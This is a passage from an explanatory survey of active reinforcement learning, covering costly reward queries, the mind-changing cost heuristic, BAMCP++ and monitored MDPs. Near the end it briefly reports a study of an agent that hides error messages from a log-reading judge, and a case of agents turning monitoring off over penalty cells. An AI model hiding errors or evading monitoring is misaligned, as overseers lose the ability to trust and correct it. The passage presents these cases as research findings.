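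An active bandit has the same structure. It has 2K actions, since the agent can choose each of the K options with or without a query, and every query costs c more than the same choice without one. The borrowed result did not quite fit because Antos and colleagues assumed two outcomes and an opponent who fixes them in advance, while Krueger and colleagues assumed random rewards and any number of options. In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) proved that, for random rewards, every algorithm has worst-case regret at least on the order of c^(1/3) × n^(2/3).

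Their proof uses a set of coins that are all fair except one, whose average reward is higher by half of (c/n)^(1/3). An agent that sees few flips behaves almost as it would if all the coins were fair, so it often misses the better coin. If it sees enough flips to find that coin, it spends as much on queries as it would have lost in reward by missing it. The constant in their published bound is positive only when there are more than six options. In *The Price of Knowledge*, Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) proved a bound with the same growth rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for two or more options.

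### Ask first, then stop for good

According to Krueger and colleagues, the best strategy is to query for some number of rounds and then never again. If the agent doesn't query in some round, it learns nothing, so it starts the next round with the same information and one fewer round in which to use anything new it learns. So if a query wasn't worth its cost in one round, it can't be worth it later. In the drug-note example, the assistant loses an expected 0.15 for each note it delays its one check.

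Schur and colleagues turned this into a full proof. They start with any plan that mixes paid and unpaid rounds, and move the paid rounds to the front in their original order. The agent learns nothing from unpaid rounds and the averages never change, so it sees the same kind of rewards and pays the same total. For the remaining rounds, it picks at random one of the unpaid choices that the original plan would have made and repeats it until the end, which leaves its expected regret unchanged. So for every plan, some ask-first plan does at least as well, whatever the options' true averages are.

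This reduces the problem to deciding when to stop, which may depend on the rewards seen so far. It also requires that conditions stay the same. If a new class of drugs comes along, or the assistant has far more notes to write than expected, it should start asking again. When the number of rounds was unknown, Tucker and colleagues started with a guess and doubled it whenever the agent ran past it. This did not harm any algorithm's performance in their tests.

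### Why standard exploration rules don't say when to ask

Bandit researchers have several well-tested rules for making an agent try options it knows little about. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent learns from every try because it always sees the reward. When it has to pay to see rewards, it can try an option a thousand times without paying and learn nothing about it, and most of the standard rules lead it to do this.

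- **Optimism** means choosing the option that would be best if every uncertain reward turned out as high as the evidence allows. An optimistic assistant assumes that the new method produces notes worth 0.8. On that assumption a check would tell it nothing it needs, so it uses the new method for every note and never asks. In an ordinary bandit, it would find out its mistake after one note. Here, if the method is bad, it never does.
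- **Thompson sampling** draws one possible set of average rewards at random, in proportion to how likely each set is, and acts as if the draw were true. An agent that takes the rewards as known has no reason to pay for them, so it doesn't ask either.
- **Learning from trial and error, with occasional random actions,** works no better. As Schulze and Evans explain, the agent learns the value of "choose this option and query" and of "choose this option without a query" separately. The first is always lower by c, so the agent learns to avoid it.

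An index rule scores each option without regard to the others and picks the highest score. Krueger and colleagues point out that no such rule can be right in general, because the choice between two options can depend on a third. Suppose option A's reward is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, like the new method's, and option B's is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. A third option has a known reward, and the agent will ask only once. If the known reward is 0.5, it is better to ask about A, which gains an average of 0.15 per later round, compared with 0.1 for B. If the known reward is 0.9, it is better to ask about B, which still gains 0.02, while asking about A gains nothing because its reward can't be higher than 0.8.

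A more promising idea is to estimate the value of information, meaning the expected gain in future reward from knowing something before acting, and to query whenever it exceeds c. This can fail if the agent values one query at a time. Suppose one option has succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and another in 10 of 20. One more success would lift the second from 0.50 to about 0.52, still far below the first option's 0.70. Because a single observation cannot change the agent's choice, the agent values it at zero and stops querying. Yet the second option would draw level after 14 successes in a row, and if it really is better, finding that out might be worth thousands of points.

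The agent has to work out the value of whole sequences of queries. If rewards are 0 or 1, it could in principle find the best plan exactly by considering every combination of successes and failures it might see. With K options and n rounds, the number of combinations grows as n^(2K). For six options and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10⁴⁸, far too many to compute.

### The mind-changing cost heuristic

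Partial-monitoring researchers already had an algorithm with the best possible growth rate for finite sets of rewards, but it did not account for the size of the query cost c. This doesn't affect the growth rate, because c is a constant, but an agent with a limited number of rounds still needs to treat a query that costs 50 differently from one that costs 2. Krueger and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that takes c into account, works well in practice and needs little computation.

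Their rule should also work at both extremes of the query cost c. When c is zero, the problem is an ordinary bandit, and the agent should spend most of its trials on the option that looks best. When c is much larger than the differences between options, it matters little which option the agent tries while it is still querying, so it should spend its few queries on close rivals to get the final choice right. These aims conflict because an agent that rarely tries the rivals learns slowly whether one of them is better.

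Their answer was the mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH). It compares what the agent would have to pay to change its mind with what it stands to lose by not doing so. The agent pays for a query if and only if

c × m̂ < α × (expected regret of committing now).

Here m̂ estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best option's estimated average reward to reach that of the best. The expected regret of committing now is how much the agent would lose on average, given what it has seen, by choosing the option that currently looks best in every remaining round. The developer sets α, a positive number that adjusts how readily the agent queries. While the condition holds, an ordinary bandit algorithm picks the option to try. Once the condition fails, the agent chooses the option that looks best in every remaining round and never queries again.

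The estimate of m̂ is

m̂ = max{1, ⌈2 × minᵢ((Tᵢ + 1) × Δ̂ᵢ)²⌉},

where Tᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried rival option i, Δ̂ᵢ is how far that option's estimated average lies below the favourite's, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The product (Tᵢ + 1) × Δ̂ᵢ is roughly the extra reward that the rival would have to collect to catch up. The square makes sense because random fluctuations add up slowly and take about d² steps to cover a distance of d.

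Suppose the agent has tried each of two options about 20 times. Its favourite averages 0.6 and the rival, with Tᵢ = 19, averages 0.5. Then m̂ = 2 × (20 × 0.1)² = 8. With so little evidence, the favourite may well be the worse option, and committing to it costs an expected 0.024 per round, or about 240 over the next 10,000 rounds. With α = 0.1, the right-hand side is 24:

- At c = 2, a change of mind costs 2 × 8 = 16, which is less than 24, so the agent asks.
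- At c = 50, it costs 400, so the agent commits to its favourite.

Suppose the agent keeps asking at c = 2 and the averages stay at 0.6 and 0.5. After about 100 trials of each option, m̂ has risen to 200 and the expected loss from committing has dropped to roughly 23. The left-hand side is then 400 and the right-hand side about 2, so the agent would have stopped well before that point.

Unlike a one-step calculation, the heuristic looks ahead over several queries. It is still crude, because it ignores how likely the agent is to change its mind and whether the change would be correct. The choice of α has to account for all such factors. Krueger and colleagues proved nothing about the resulting regret.

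### How well the heuristic worked

They tested it on simulated options with rewards of 0 or 1, over 10,000 rounds, at query costs of 2 and 50. All the algorithms chose which option to try with the same bandit method, DMED, and differed only in how they decided whether to pay. One competing algorithm used the knowledge gradient, a formula for the value of several queries in a row. Nobody knew how to compute it efficiently for rewards of 0 or 1, so the team approximated the rewards with bell curves.

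Two simpler competitors ignored the query cost. One queried with probability 1/t in round t, which comes to about ten queries in 10,000 rounds, whether those queries cost 20 points in total or 500. The other stopped querying once DMED had only one option left to try. Both sometimes did badly as a result. According to the paper, MCCH "never quite beats the other algorithms", but it performed more reliably across different query costs.

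A second test, at c = 2, used six options: one with an average reward of 0.7, one with 0.5 and four with 0.4. An agent that always chose the second-best option would lose 2,000 points, as much as it would lose by making 1,000 queries. The researchers compared MCCH at various values of α with an agent that stopped asking after a preset number of rounds. MCCH had slightly lower average regret, but its main advantage was that its performance depended much less on α than the other agent's did on the stopping round. A developer who doesn't know how much the options' average rewards differ has no good way to choose a stopping round in advance.

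This is thin evidence from a self-described preliminary paper. The six-option case is also fairly easy, because the best option was 0.2 better than the next. By the worst-case formula, the hardest difference at c = 2 and 10,000 rounds is around 0.06, less than a third of that.

Tucker and colleagues later gave this one-line heuristic a harder test, with two options, a query cost of c = 1 and between 1,000 and 100,000 rounds, and varied the difference between the options. MCCH committed earlier than their own algorithms and was much more likely to commit to the wrong option. It did well when the difference was small or there were few rounds, because a wrong choice then loses little reward and stopping early saves on queries. It fell behind as the difference or the number of rounds grew. In their supplement, they report that MCCH did better than two of their algorithms at query costs above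 1 and worse at lower ones. In a repeat of Schulze and Evans's own bandit test, with at most 40 rounds, MCCH also outperformed the tree-search method they had designed to replace such rules.

### What later bandit theory added

Some of the theory was older than the 2016 paper. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014), by Seldin and colleagues, had already analysed a closely related problem, though Krueger and colleagues did not cite it. There the rewards are adversarial, meaning that an opponent may set them in any pattern, and in each round the learner may pay c for each option whose reward it wants to see, including options it did not choose. With N options, worst-case regret grows at most in proportion to

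(cN ln N)^(1/3) × n^(2/3) + √(n ln N),

and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. If c is zero, only the second term remains, and the familiar √n returns. Tucker and colleagues presented the cube root of c as new in 2023, and for their problem it was, but it had already appeared here.

An agent that faces an adversary can never safely stop asking to see rewards, since a good option may turn bad at any time. If each option's average reward is constant, continued asking is wasteful. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) gives one algorithm for both situations, and Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, extend the idea to rewards that depend on a visible context, such as which user is visiting a website. Regret grows roughly as n^(2/3) against an adversary but only about as fast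 as the logarithm of n when the averages are constant.

The slower growth is consistent with the n^(2/3) bound because that bound assumes the worst difference Δ for the given number of rounds. For any fixed Δ, the agent eventually has enough evidence, and more rounds add little regret. Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies n^(2/3) by 100 but only doubles the logarithm. Schur and colleagues found that, for a fixed Δ, each inferior option contributes regret in proportion to (Δ + c)/Δ². At Δ = 0.2 and c = 2, this factor is 55, compared with 5 if observations are free.

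Tucker and colleagues also showed that a simple rule attains the best worst-case rate. The agent runs an ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret after m rounds is at most B√m, for some constant B, and pays to see only the first (Bn/2c)^(2/3) rewards. With B = 2, a cost of c = 1 per reward and n = 1,000,000 rounds, it pays for 10,000 rewards, even when the best option is obvious after fifty. Schur and colleagues also found that the rule paid for too many rewards in their experiments.

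A second algorithm stops paying to see rewards once the evidence identifies the best option with enough confidence, or once the largest plausible difference between the options is so small that a wrong choice would lose less reward than finding out would cost. When the researchers removed the second condition, the algorithm performed considerably worse on options that were close in value.

All these results assume that every query costs the same, but a pharmacist can check a note on a single well-studied drug faster than one on a combination of five. Schur and colleagues let the cost differ between options and allowed similar options to have similar rewards, so an agent can learn about an expensive option partly by observing similar, cheaper ones. In one simulation built to favour this strategy, their algorithm's regret hardly changed as the cost of the most expensive observations rose, while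 the regret of Tucker's two algorithms increased. For independent options with equal costs, they also improved the dependence on the number of options, K, from K^(2/3) to K^(1/3), which reduces that factor from 100 to 10 when there are 1,000 options.

When the situation varies from round to round, asking first and then stopping is no longer the best plan, because a new kind of case can make a question worthwhile at any time. Tucker and colleagues' third algorithm asks whenever the answer would reduce an upper limit on its future losses by more than the query cost, c. They tested it on records from Yahoo's front page, where the agent picked one of 20 articles for each visitor, at query costs of 0.01 and 0.1. After 1,000 rounds it did as well as a model that had learned from all the data with no query cost. They presented this as evidence for the value of scalable oversight, since the algorithm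 had saved labels by choosing which visitors to ask about. The rule that always made a preset number of queries did much worse, because it kept asking for answers it did not need.

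## Which rewards should an agent ask about when its actions have later effects?

A bandit agent only has to find out which option is best. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each step also affects later ones, and the pharmacist could score any step, from the assistant's search terms to its draft. In the second half of their 2016 paper, Krueger and colleagues studied which rewards are worth asking about in this setting.

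At every step of an episode, the agent chooses an action and decides, before it sees where the action leads, whether to observe the reward at a query cost c. As in a bandit, a query is worthwhile only if the answer is worth more than c, but in an MDP the answer's value depends heavily on where in the task the action comes.

### Rewards that cannot change a decision

Krueger and colleagues call a state unavoidable if the agent visits it equally often under every policy. Its reward counts towards the total but adds the same amount whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. For example, a chess player sees the starting board exactly once per game, and learning how good it is wouldn't help her choose a move.

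Schulze and Evans designed two small MDPs to illustrate this, Late Fork and Early Fork. In both, the agent has a choice at only one state, and its actions always lead to the same place.

In Late Fork, the choice comes at the end. For example, an assistant might always take the same four steps of searching and reading, then pick one of two styles of draft. If rewards never vary, asking about each action once is enough to learn its reward. At c = 0.5, asking about all six actions costs 3 points. Asking about only the two drafts costs 1 point and leads to the same decision.

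In Early Fork, the choice comes at the start. Suppose the assistant picks one of two databases, and each database commits it to a different series of five steps. With database A, the first step earns 0.9 and the other four earn 0.1 each, for a total of 1.3. With database B, the first step earns 0.2 and the other four earn 0.5 each, for a total of 2.2. An agent that asked only about the first step would choose A and earn 0.9 points less on every note. Here the agent should ask about all ten actions, because each reward contributes to the value of the initial choice.

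Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Learn*, use a quantity that covers both cases. For two policies π and π′, the reward sensitivity of action a in state s is

d^π(s, a) − d^π′(s, a),

where d^π(s, a) is the probability that an agent following π reaches s and takes a at a given step. Multiplying each sensitivity by the average reward and adding up the results gives the difference in value between the two policies. The sensitivity of an unavoidable action is zero, so its reward drops out of the sum. In Late Fork only the two drafts have a sensitivity other than zero, while in Early Fork all ten actions do. Zhang and colleagues' learner starts with old records and chooses where to sample from a simulator. By concentrating on comparisons between policies that were still hard to settle, it needed 3 to 22 times fewer queries than learners that spread their queries evenly or sent them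 where the records were thin.

The same reasoning works when the agent has many choices. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The two routes that might be best both collect the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four foods. The paper's algorithm finds the two plausible policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then asks the question that should reduce this uncertainty most. In a simulated corridor where a swimming robot had to stop at a goal, the algorithm's regret after 20 queries was 2.4, compared with between 11.8 and 13.3 for three competing methods.

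This precision took about 40 hours of computing per run, compared with two or three for the competing methods. On a few standard robot tasks, the algorithm also did worse than choosing queries at random.

### Learning how the environment works for free

The agent sees where its actions lead for free, but seeing the rewards costs money. Krueger and colleagues pointed out that the best plan may therefore be to explore first without asking, learn which states are reachable and which are unavoidable, and only then pay to see rewards. An action without a query teaches the agent nothing in a bandit, but in an MDP it may reveal a route to a useful state.

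Their own experiments didn't test this plan, because the agents knew from the start how the environment worked. Kong and Yang later gave it a mathematical guarantee in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023). Their agent explores without any rewards, then asks a person whether selected actions were good or bad. The number of questions grows with episode length and the complexity of the person's standards, but not with the complexity of the environment or how close to optimal the final policy has to be. Standard algorithms need more rewards as either of the last two increases.

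Kong and Yang's guarantee does not count poor actions taken during exploration. In active reinforcement learning those actions count in full, so a hospital that lets its assistant experiment on a thousand notes has to accept those notes even if some are poor.

### How many times to ask

Krueger and colleagues built their algorithms on posterior sampling, the MDP version of Thompson sampling. This method gives the agent no reason to incur a query cost to observe a reward, so the agent needs a separate rule for when to query. The simplest rule is to ask for the reward the first N times the agent takes each action in each state.

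To choose N, they proposed simulating the consequences:

1. Draw some possible environments from the agent's current beliefs.
2. For each candidate value of N, simulate the agent's whole run in those environments, including what it would learn and what it would pay.
3. Use the value of N with the best average result.

Simulating whole runs is slow, so the agent can compare only a few candidates. A faster approximation assumes that the agent learns the rewards it asks about without travelling to those states. The agent can repeat this before every episode, so that N always suits the number of episodes left.

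A single N still wastes queries on unavoidable states. The researchers therefore estimated a separate value of information for each action a in each state s:

VOI = E[V(informed policy) − V(ignorant policy)].

V is the total reward that a policy earns in one episode, and the average is over the environments that the agent considers possible. The paper defines the ignorant and informed policies in two ways. In the greedy version, the ignorant policy is the one the current agent follows, and the informed policy is the one it would follow after learning the reward for a in s. In the omniscient version, the informed agent knows every reward, and the ignorant agent knows every reward except the one for a in s.

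The versions can give different results in Early Fork. Suppose the agent believes that database A is better by 3 points in total, and that learning any one reward could plausibly change this estimate by at most 1 point. Greedy VOI is then zero for all ten actions, so the agent asks nothing. Omniscient VOI can still be positive, because in some possible environments the other nine rewards almost cancel A's lead and the tenth determines which database is better.

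The number of queries for each action is then

N(s, a) = k × E × VOI / c,

where E is the number of episodes left and k is a positive number that the developer sets to make the agent more or less eager to ask. With k = 1, 1,000 episodes left and a VOI of 0.02, the agent asks 20 times at c = 1 and twice at c = 10. For an unavoidable action, VOI is zero and the agent never asks.

This is a rule of thumb. It values a query as if the answer revealed the reward exactly, although each query returns only one noisy sample, and it ignores what the agent gives up by travelling to a remote state to ask. It also makes the number of queries proportional to the number of episodes, while in the hardest bandit problems the number worth making grows only as n^(2/3). An agent with a fixed k may therefore make too many queries over a long run.

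### The chain and the long Y

Krueger and colleagues tested these methods over 4,096 episodes, at query costs of 1 and 10. One environment was a chain of ten states with a reward only at the far end. Another, the "long Y", also had length ten, but the only states the agent could avoid were the two at the tips of the fork.

The VOI methods did better in the long Y because they didn't ask about unavoidable states. In the chain, the agents that set a single N by fast simulation did better, and the results were similar in a small grid with rewards along its diagonal. The VOI agents earned more reward in the chain, but the deductions for their queries cancelled the advantage. They also asked relatively little in the early episodes, when an answer would be useful for longest. The researchers traced this to their estimates of VOI, which used a single sampled environment. In many such samples, learning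 a reward makes no difference even if it is worth knowing.

An agent that never asked about rewards did "remarkably well" in the chain when each query cost 10. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and the agents' somewhat optimistic beliefs about the rewards. The size of the query cost also helps to explain it. If the end of the chain is worth one point and each of the ten states offers two actions, a perfect agent could earn at most 4,096 points in the whole run. Asking 25 times about each of the twenty actions, as one of the paper's baseline agents could do, would cost 5,000. Sometimes the best number of questions is close to zero, and a method that always asks will then do worse than one that never asks.

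The evidence is limited. The researchers tuned the baselines by hand on earlier experiments, left k at 1, and warned readers not to treat the results as a rigorous evaluation. The experiments do show that a good rule has to treat states differently and change as the number of remaining episodes falls.

### Questions as moves in a larger game

Schulze and Evans wanted a method that would work out the value of a query without a separate formula. They used the Bayes-adaptive MDP, an established construction whose state includes both the agent's situation and its beliefs about the environment, so that an action can change either or both.

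To model rewards that the agent can observe only at a cost, they gave each action two versions, one with a query and one without. If the agent doesn't ask, it receives a null reward (⊥) and doesn't change its beliefs about the rewards. If it asks, it incurs the query cost c, observes the reward and updates its beliefs. In the earlier drug-note example, the agent begins with a 50 percent belief that the new method is good, and a check makes it certain whether the method is good. A query becomes an ordinary action with an immediate cost and a chance of reaching a better-informed state. An agent following the best policy in this enlarged MDP asks exactly when asking is worthwhile, given its initial beliefs.

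Finding that policy exactly is impractical, because the number of possible beliefs is enormous. Schulze and Evans adapted an approximate method called BAMCP, which Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, had developed for ordinary reinforcement learning. It builds a tree of possible futures by running many simulations from the present state. Each simulation has four stages:

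1. The program draws one complete environment from the agent's current beliefs and uses it for the whole simulation.
2. Inside the tree, it picks the action with the highest value of Q + u√(ln n / nₐ). Q is the action's average result so far, n is the number of earlier visits to this point, nₐ is the number of times the program chose this action there, and u is a constant. The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried.
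3. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds one new point and plays out the remaining steps with a quick rule called the rollout policy.
4. It adds the total reward to the average for each action it took inside the tree.

The agent then takes the action with the best average, observes the result, updates its beliefs and starts again. Guez and colleagues proved that the averages converge on the values of the best possible plan as the number of simulations grows without limit. Schulze and Evans's adaptation keeps this guarantee, but in practice the agent hardly ever asked about rewards.

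### The vicious circle and two repairs

BAMCP's rollout policy comes from a Q-learner, a simple program that estimates the long-run value of each action from observed rewards. Schulze and Evans identified a vicious circle. The Q-learner improves only if the agent asks for real rewards, and the agent asks only if queries prove worthwhile in its simulations. Queries are worthwhile there only if later actions use the answers, but an untrained Q-learner acts more or less at random.

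In their two-option bandit with twelve rounds and c = 0.5, the agent initially estimates each option's success rate at 0.5. One observed success raises the estimate for that option to 0.75. One failure lowers it to 0.25, and the agent should then switch to the other option, still at 0.5. A single query therefore raises the expected reward in each of the eleven remaining rounds from 0.5 to 0.625, for a total gain of 1.375 points, or 0.875 after subtracting c.

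But if the simulated agent chooses at random in those eleven rounds, it still averages 0.5 per round, and the query appears to lose 0.5 points with no benefit. Even if the agent uses the answer correctly, two further queries that teach it nothing useful would subtract a full point and cancel the gain.

Schulze and Evans's improved algorithm, BAMCP++, changes two things. The first, delayed tree expansion, makes the program run several rollouts from a new point in the search tree before it starts to favour some actions there. Averaging the results gives a less noisy estimate, so the program is less likely to dismiss a query after one unlucky simulation.

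The second change is to the rollouts. In BAMCP, the rollout policy would be no more likely to choose an option again even if it had given a reward ten times out of ten in that simulation. BAMCP++ gives each simulation its own copy of the Q-learner, which keeps learning from the simulated rewards that the agent queries. If a query reveals a good option early in the simulation, the copy can choose that option in later rounds, so the simulation's total reward includes the benefit of the query. This extra learning makes each rollout slower.

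### How well BAMCP++ worked

The bandit test had two options, with true success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, and lasted up to 40 rounds. Both algorithms ran 200,000 simulations. BAMCP scored close to random choice. With 30 rounds, the best plan certainly includes a query in the first few, but BAMCP almost never made one. BAMCP++ mostly came close to the score of an agent that always picks the better option and loses points for three queries. Over 40 rounds, that agent would score 30.5 points, compared with 20 for random choice.

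BAMCP++ was weaker when there were fewer than about 15 rounds. With exactly 15, it still rated not asking above asking after 100,000 simulations.

The same difficulty arises when the agent sees its rewards without having to ask. Schulze and Evans also ran the original BAMCP on an ordinary reinforcement learning task of this kind, in which the agent must travel all the way round one of two loops to discover that it is the better one. BAMCP did very well with loops of length four, but its performance fell quickly as the loops grew longer, and at length ten it did no better than a simple Q-learner.

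On a three-state version of Late Fork, BAMCP++ sometimes asked about the reward at the fork, where asking mattered, but never at the two unavoidable steps. It learned this without being programmed to treat the fork differently.

The main comparison included 25 random MDPs, each with five states and three actions, and several larger forks. Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH) for MDPs and with a Q-learner that asks about each action a fixed number of times. The table gives average total reward after query costs, at c = 0.5. An agent could earn at most one point per episode on a fork.

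| Task | BAMCP++ | MCCH | Fixed number of queries per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late Fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Early Fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 25.9 | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| Early Fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Late Fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
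| Late Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 41.2 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Early Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ scored higher than the fixed rule on the random MDPs without asking more questions, so it seems to have chosen better questions. It also scored higher on every fork task with 30 episodes, though once by only 0.1. With 50 episodes, the fixed rule scored higher on every fork task, and it led by ten points on the longest one.

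The choice of tasks helped the fixed rule somewhat. All rewards were 0 or 1, so none varied widely, and the best actions were rarely almost equal. Under those conditions, one number of queries suits nearly every action. If some rewards varied a thousand times more than others, a fixed number would be far too high for some actions and too low for others. MCCH had a different advantage. It did badly when it used the same settings for every type of task, so the researchers tuned it separately for each type, but they tuned the other two methods only once, on the random MDPs.

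### Why the search does not scale

The longest task has 50 episodes of five steps each, or 250 steps in total. Queries at the beginning reduce the agent's total reward, and the agent makes up the loss over dozens of later episodes. A simulation shows the value of the first query only if the simulated agent also asks about enough of the other actions, compares the two branches correctly and then keeps choosing the better one. Few simulations meet all these conditions. BAMCP++ had the same 200,000 simulations per decision as on the short tasks, although there were vastly more possible futures.

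The guarantee of convergence is little help here because it doesn't establish how many simulations are enough. Asking indiscriminately becomes relatively less wasteful as the task gets longer, because the agent has more time to use what it learns. Tree search therefore lost its advantage on the long tasks, where good information is most valuable.

One way round this is to do the hard computation in advance. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on many related environments, so that the agent learned both to form beliefs about a new one and to explore it efficiently. It then needed no planning when used. Schulze was a co-author, but they tested the method on a grid and on simulated robots, where the agent could see rewards without asking for them. Later work, such as *VariBASed* by de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), combines learned beliefs with planning.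 *VariBASed* still describes the exact calculation as hopelessly intractable, and its tests covered only a small grid and a function-optimisation problem. Extra planning helped on the grid but slightly hurt performance on the other task.

Other researchers have used simpler rules that don't require the agent to simulate the distant benefits of an answer. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) replaces the cost per query with a hard limit on the number of queries. The agent asks when its confidence interval is wider than one divided by the square root of the available budget, so with 400 queries available it asks if the interval is wider than 0.05. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each query has a cost, and the agent asks only when its performance has stalled or got worse.

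### What the two papers assume about the person

Both Oxford papers assume that the agent sees a reward as soon as it asks, can ask only about its current action, incurs the same cost for every query and receives a truthful answer. These assumptions simplify the problem, but some matter more than others for human feedback.

The fixed penalty for asking about a reward is probably the easiest assumption to drop, as later work on bandits has done. Monitored MDPs, a more recent model, also allow for rewards that the agent can never observe.

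Requiring immediate answers about current actions is a more serious restriction. An agent that acts many times a second cannot wait for a person, and even the slow drug-note assistant would be idle for two hours while the pharmacist checked one step. Saving the work and letting her score selected parts later would be more practical, provided that the record contains everything important.

*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers and removes this restriction by choosing which states in a stored dataset to label. The most useful states to label were those along the best paths, nearby states from which the agent could recover after a mistake, and dangerous states. No simple selection rule worked in every task. In a cliff-walking task with 30 percent of states labelled, picking states that the latest policy visited gave an average return of −93, compared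 with −1,275 for picking at random. In a task with two rooms joined by a narrow passage, picking at random did better, because the other rules tended to miss the rarely visited passage.

Truthful answers matter most, but an agent can still learn from inconsistent ones. Both papers allow for rewards that vary at random, and if a person's errors are also random, the agent can average them out by asking more often. However, twice as much noise requires about four times as many answers. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave live feedback on agents playing simple games, and their scores for nearly identical behaviour often differed widely. Participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar rewards, but a reward-learning method did almost as well with their ratings as with simulated ones.

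Repeating a question cannot remove a systematic error in the answers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer while a person judges it from a log. If the agent hides its error messages, a person who isn't sceptical enough will rate the work too highly, and the agent learns to keep hiding errors. It may also learn to produce long logs to prove that it succeeded, even though the person would rather not read them.

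An agent that chooses when to ask for rewards would be especially vulnerable to such errors, because it looks for answers that could change its policy, treats them as correct and eventually stops asking. If the pharmacist consistently overrates drafts written in a confident style, 25 queries will only make the assistant more certain that the style is good, and it will then write every remaining note that way without asking again.

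## What if some rewards can never be seen?

In the Oxford papers, an agent that pays the query cost always sees its reward. But the pharmacist goes home at night and may not be qualified to judge notes on children's doses, so some notes would go unscored whatever the hospital was willing to pay. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced a model that covers such cases. They described active reinforcement learning as perhaps the closest existing framework, but a simpler one.

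### The environment and the monitor

A monitored MDP has two parts. The environment is an ordinary MDP with states sᵉ, actions aᵉ and rewards rᵉ. The monitor is a second process, with its own states sᵐ, actions aᵐ and rewards rᵐ, and it determines what the agent sees. At each step the agent chooses aᵉ and aᵐ together. In place of rᵉ it receives

r̂ᵉ = M(rᵉ, sᵐ, aᵐ),

where the monitor function M, which may be random, returns either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable". The agent always sees rᵐ, which is usually zero or a cost. Its aim is to maximise

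E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹(rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ)],

and this sum includes every rᵉ that it never sees. What the agent does in the environment can change the monitor's state, so walking to a switch may turn monitoring on. The monitor's state never changes rᵉ itself.

Several familiar situations differ only in the monitor:

| Situation | Monitor states | Monitor actions | When the agent sees rᵉ | Monitor reward rᵐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
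| Ordinary MDP | one | none | always | 0 |
| Paying a fixed price to ask | one | ask, don't ask | when it asks | −c for asking |
| Supervisor who may leave | present, absent | none | when she is present | 0 |
| Button in the room | on, off | none | when monitoring is on | a cost per step while on |

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the supervisor. When she leaves, the task stays the same, because she would give the same rewards if she were there.

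An example from Parisi and colleagues shows why the two parts are kept separate. A household robot spills water while its owner is out. Her later annoyance could be modeled as a delayed penalty, but if the floor dries before she returns, the robot would learn that spilling is harmless. In a monitored MDP, a single penalty for spilling in front of the owner is also evidence about spilling when she is away.

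The model drops several of the Oxford assumptions. The penalty for seeing a reward can vary, a request can fail, and the agent may have no way to make one. The model keeps the assumption that the agent sees a reward at the step that earned it or not at all, so the pharmacist still can't score saved work on Friday afternoon. M could in principle return a false number, but the convergence proofs and the experiments assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing, so they don't cover a pharmacist who overrates confident notes.

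An agent in a monitored MDP knows what state it is in but does not always see its reward. Other researchers study agents that must give up some reward to observe the state, and so may not know what state they are in.

### What to do with a missing reward

Suppose an agent can walk round either of two loops. On the first, it loses 10 points on the way out and earns 2 on the way back. On the second, it loses 1 and earns 1. The agent loses no points by monitoring. If it counts unseen rewards as zero, it can turn monitoring off on the way out and on again on the way back. It will then conclude that the first loop earns 2 points per trip, although each trip really loses 8.

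Parisi and colleagues tested this and four other treatments of missing rewards on a grid of nine cells. The goal was worth 1 point, penalty cells cost 10, and monitoring cost 0.2 per step. All 100 runs of each method led to the same result:

| Treatment of missing rewards | Ask for monitoring | Ask, with penalty cells | Button, with penalty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | fails | fails | fails |
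| Learn nothing from those steps | fails | fails | fails |
| Add separate value estimates for environment and monitor | optimal | optimal | fails |
| Choose the environment action first, then the monitor action | optimal | optimal | fails |
| Fill them in from a reward model | optimal | optimal | optimal |

Agents that counted missing rewards as zero walked over the penalty cells when monitoring was off. Agents that skipped steps with missing rewards learned how to act only with monitoring on, so they kept giving up reward to be monitored, and they moved at random when monitoring was off. The reward model here is a table of the average observed reward for each action in each environment state. It works because an average learned with monitoring on remains valid with monitoring off.

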